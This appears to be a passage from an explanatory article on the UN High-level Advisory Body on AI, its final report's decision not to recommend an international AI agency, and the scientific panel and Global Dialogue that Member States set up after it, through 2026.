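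The members had argued about whether to make specific proposals. Schaake told reporters at Davos that some wanted to "put a marker down now" because otherwise nobody would care about the report. She had urged modesty, since the group could hardly claim to know how to govern AI globally after six weeks of meetings. Manyika said that most members did not want to copy an existing model, such as the IPCC, and preferred to agree on functions before choosing a form. Guterres thought the group was right to avoid specific proposals while opening a discussion.

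The list of functions was a rather thin "analysis of options". It described what an institution could do, but to choose between institutions, governments would also need to know what each would cost, who would object and how well similar ones have worked. The principles and functions were also preliminary recommendations only in a loose sense. Kaye found the principles "somewhat abstract" and pointed out that members had identified the concentration of power in a few companies and countries as a central problem but had not discussed competition law. He also doubted that making national rules compatible, one of their main remedies, would do much to reduce that concentration. The duty to respect industry prerogatives might have contributed to the omission of competition law, but the deadline is enough to explain it.

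### The final report and the agency question

The UN published the final report on 19 September 2024, 19 days after the deadline. The terms of reference set that deadline for submission, not publication, so members may have given Guterres the text earlier. Member States adopted the Global Digital Compact only three days after the report was published, so any influence the body had on its wording must have come through the interim report, briefings and whatever members shared in advance.

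The seven recommendations address the general part of the mandate in far more detail than the interim report did. Members proposed a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and expertise, a global fund, a framework for data and the AI office. To avoid duplication, they wanted existing organisations to do much of the work. For example, ITU and the other standards bodies would help set up the standards exchange.

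The Advisory Body considered an AI agency but concluded in its final report that "we do not currently recommend establishing such an agency". This was mainly because its consultations had convinced members that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and because Member States had little appetite for an expensive new organisation.

They also explained why the IAEA was a poor model. Nuclear technology depends on specific materials, and states control much of what is needed to use them, whereas AI is a loose term for many technologies, and companies hold much of the most powerful capability. Under the IAEA's bargain, countries get help with peaceful uses in return for guarantees against weapons. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, but members expected AI weapons to be cheap to build and easy to hide.

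Members did not rule out an agency. They listed developments that might justify one: the prospect of AI systems that no one can control or contain, the deployment of systems that no one can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". They also listed what an agency might do, from setting safety norms to investigating incidents and verifying that states meet their obligations. Of the points in the terms of reference, they covered an agency's functions, said little about its form beyond lessons from other institutions, and offered the list of developments instead of a timeline.

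Members warned that, because AI is fast and opaque, governments that wait for a threat before they respond may be too late. But in the meantime they mostly proposed to keep watch, through the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. If the warning is right, governments should probably negotiate an agency before the thresholds are reached, since treaties take years. Member States' lack of appetite for an agency is a good reason to expect them to refuse, but a weaker reason for independent experts not to propose one. The members admitted that they had hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition", and wrote that they had resolved to do both, but on the agency they settled for what seemed feasible.

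### "Majority consensus" and the disagreements behind it

The final report opens with a notice that it represents "a majority consensus". The phrase is odd, because consensus in UN practice normally means that nobody objects, while a majority can outvote the rest. The notice also calls the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". The terms of reference contain no voting rule, and the report records no votes. This wording let a Microsoft executive, a Russian academic and a Pakistani digital rights campaigner put their names to the same text without defending every line of it. But readers can't tell how many members had doubts about a given recommendation, such as the decision not to propose an agency.

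Members' own accounts of their disagreements are few and polite. In its list of risks, OSET had rated a failure to reach timely consensus as high. When a *Financial Times* reporter asked at Davos what the arguments were about, Manyika described a divide between members from the global South, who tended to be optimistic about AI but worried about exclusion, and those from the North. Some members had wanted to concentrate on long-term risks and others on present ones, but he said that this debate did not last long. Bremmer spoke of "a lot of debate and disagreement", though none over the fundamental principles, while Kitano called the process learning rather than disagreement. All three were sitting with Guterres and Gill, eight months before the final report, so their answers reveal little about the later arguments over an agency. The final report focuses on "near-term opportunities and risks",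 as the members more concerned with the present had wanted.

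## The end of the mandate and the scientific panel that followed, September 2024 to 2026

### How the Advisory Body ended

The Advisory Body's one-year term ended in late October 2024. Guterres could have extended it but apparently did not. The UN's web page on the group gives its term as "12 months from 26 October 2023", and the UN's *FAQ* on the later scientific panel calls it a temporary group that "concluded its work in 2024". Neither page mentions an extension, and the UN does not seem to have announced whether Guterres considered one.

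The Secretary-General had little reason to extend the Advisory Body. When Member States adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, they kept the next step, designing new AI institutions, for themselves. An extended Advisory Body would have needed new donor money to advise on a negotiation that governments were already running.

### What Member States took from the final report

Member States adopted two of the seven recommendations almost as the Advisory Body had made them. In paragraph 56 of the Compact, they committed to setting up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the scientific panel) and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". They left the details to later talks, where they cut the dialogue from the two meetings a year that the Advisory Body wanted to one meeting of up to two days.

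Member States were more cautious about money. The Advisory Body had proposed a global fund, with independent governance, to pay for things like shared computing and data sets, but in paragraph 63 they asked Guterres only for "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take this proposal into account. IISD reported in January 2025 that he would soon report on these options. In its July 2026 statement to the *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking for financing to back governments' commitments.

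Member States adopted three other recommendations only as encouragement. They called on existing standards organisations to collaborate instead of creating a standards exchange. They encouraged partnerships and promised to use existing UN mechanisms in place of a network of training centres. They also promised to promote cooperation on data sets, but the AI provisions contain nothing like the common rules on the origin and use of training data that the Advisory Body wanted.

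### From OSET to a permanent office

The Advisory Body had recommended an AI office, but in paragraph 72 Member States asked Guterres to propose an office for digital cooperation in general, built on OSET. The General Assembly approved the new office on 24 December 2024. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies replaced OSET on 1 January 2025, with Gill still in charge.

The change gave the office more secure funding. OSET had received $5.27 million in voluntary contributions between January 2021 and November 2024, according to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report on Guterres's budget request. Guterres asked for 16 posts on the regular budget and $2.7 million for 2025 for the new office. Ten of the posts were new, and donors had been paying for the other six, including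 Gill's.

OSET's two largest donors were the European Union, which gave $1.79 million, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which gave $1.5 million. Vilas Dhar, a member of the Advisory Body, headed the foundation. The final report thanks 14 donors, but the foundation is not among them. The budget committee does not date the gifts, so they may have been unrelated to the Advisory Body. A public register of members' interests would still have included Dhar's connection to the foundation.

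The new office does most of what the Advisory Body wanted from an AI office: it supports the scientific panel and the dialogue, advises the UN's leadership and coordinates with other agencies. But it covers all "emerging technologies", not just AI, and the UN told the committee it had no single definition of that term. The office also doesn't support a standards exchange or global fund, because Member States did not create them.

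UN agencies had reason to worry about a larger central office, and the Secretariat assured the committee that it would practise "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". The committee still wanted a full map of the UN's existing coordination groups to avoid overlap. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Governance Needs the IGF More Than It Needs a New UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* favoured the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, over the new office. It also asked why an office created to carry out the Compact should outlive it.

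### Negotiating the scientific panel

Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the scientific panel, which ended on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. Governments had disagreed over how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a larger part in nominating its experts. Countries of the global North "fervently opposed" any such channel.

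Both sides could cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. This gives them a stake in the findings, but each assessment takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) drew on earlier institutions to suggest a compromise. Under the design in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), experts would draft the annual report, and a separate advisory council could review it to give it political legitimacy. Member States did not create such a council.

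The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) contains the rules that member states agreed on. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when they see a need, all on non-military AI. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.

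The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, giving "due consideration" to Member States' nominations. The General Assembly then appoints the panel's members. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Under these rules, Gill could not have joined the Advisory Body, and only two of its three American members could have served.

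Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so during their term. This is a clear advance on the Advisory Body. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and does not specify when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

### The members and the vote

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. It sought specialists in fields from machine learning and robotics to ethics, according to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Guterres later said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that ITU, UNESCO and Gill's office had reviewed the candidates. He proposed 40 candidates on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General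 Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

The Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February, by 117 votes to 2, for a term ending on 11 February 2029. The United States requested the vote, although it had let the resolution pass without one six months earlier. Its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence", according to the UN's summary of the meeting. Paraguay cast the only other vote against. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 Member States did not vote.

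Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, saying his links to a state-owned bank might create a conflict of interest. The UN's *Panel Members* lists him as Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, Ukraine could not vote against him alone.

None of the 39 members of the Advisory Body sits on the scientific panel, but the regional balance hardly changed. By nationality, 15 panel members come from the Western European and Others group, ten from Asia-Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Africa has two more seats than it had on the Advisory Body, but at least four of its eight members work at universities in Europe or North America.

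Four members work for large American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Most of the others are academics. The resolution does not bar government employees, but the list includes no minister or head of a regulator, whereas the Advisory Body had both.

### The first year of work

On 3 March 2026 the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The members first met in person in Madrid in April, according to the panel's website. The UN had announced that the panel's first annual report would come out in July, but the report it released on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting, was preliminary.

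The panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, from AI science and economics to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its main warning was that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the risk of losing human control over AI agents, as announced in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Advisory Body had concentrated instead on near-term opportunities and risks.

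The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The session produced a summary by the co-chairs rather than a negotiated agreement. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, had warned against two days of scripted national statements and noted that the UN had allocated no new regular-budget money to the process.

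A second session is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs are to consult governments on shared priorities for AI governance, which could take the process slightly beyond discussion. The Advisory Body had also wanted governments to use the dialogue to report serious AI incidents to one another, but the resolution does not list incidents among the topics.

### The two bodies compared

| | Advisory Body | Scientific panel |
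|---|---|---|
| Founding authority | Secretary-General | General Assembly |
| Appointment | Secretary-General, after a public call and nominations from Member States | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list after an open call |
| Nationality and affiliation | General balance, no numerical limit | At most two members of the same nationality or affiliation |
| Company employees | Allowed | Allowed |
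| Government employees | Allowed | Allowed, but no UN employees |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule in the terms of reference | Members must disclose them, with no duty to publish |
| Task | Recommend how to govern AI internationally | Assess existing research on non-military AI without prescribing policy |
| Duration | One year, with an option to extend | Three-year terms; the Assembly may review the mandate from late 2027 |
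| Funding | Donors | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |

Guterres set up the Advisory Body much faster than Member States set up the scientific panel. He convened it about three months after announcing it to the Security Council, and it published its interim report eight weeks later. Member States appointed the panel almost 17 months after the Compact. Most of that time went into negotiating and recruiting, which should not delay later reports.

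Neither design is clearly more independent. Governments voted on the members of the scientific panel, which they had not done for the Advisory Body, but they could vote only on a list that Guterres had drawn up. They do not approve the panel's reports, and the UN states that it does not review or approve the findings either.

According to Oweke, governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. In the resolution, they asked for support from across the UN system. Gill and his office nevertheless coordinate the secretariat, which includes staff from ITU and UNESCO. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had recommended a similar arrangement, but with an AI office in the role the new office now has.

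Some of the sharpest criticism of the panel comes from Virginia Dignum, a former member of the Advisory Body, and her co-authors. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and that its report includes no declarations of members' interests. They want a standing committee on conflicts of interest and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. They also object that the report smooths over disagreement with a note that no member endorses every point. The criticism is not wrong, but it is a little awkward coming from Dignum, because the Advisory Body's final report, to which she put her name, has a very similar note and also omits donors' amounts.

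The scientific panel has a stronger claim to acceptance by Member States than the Advisory Body had, because they founded it and appointed its members in a vote, which the Advisory Body never faced. But the vote also recorded the opposition of the United States, home to several of the companies whose technology the panel assesses. The panel's supporters also have different priorities. After the vote, the European Union stressed scientific excellence and independence, while China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue". The United Kingdom asked the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish their procedures. Oweke thinks the panel has wide freedom to set its own rules because governments could not agree on them, and warns that scientists completely isolated from governments risk being ignored.

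The panel's future is not assured, although the UN calls it a "standing" mechanism. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during the review of the Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027, well before the first members' terms end.

Member States also gave the panel a narrower mandate than Guterres had given the Advisory Body. Because the mandate is "non-prescriptive", the panel's members can describe a danger but cannot recommend an institution to deal with it. The Advisory Body had suggested that the panel commission research on whether the world needs an AI agency, and the members could perhaps still survey the evidence on that question without making a recommendation.
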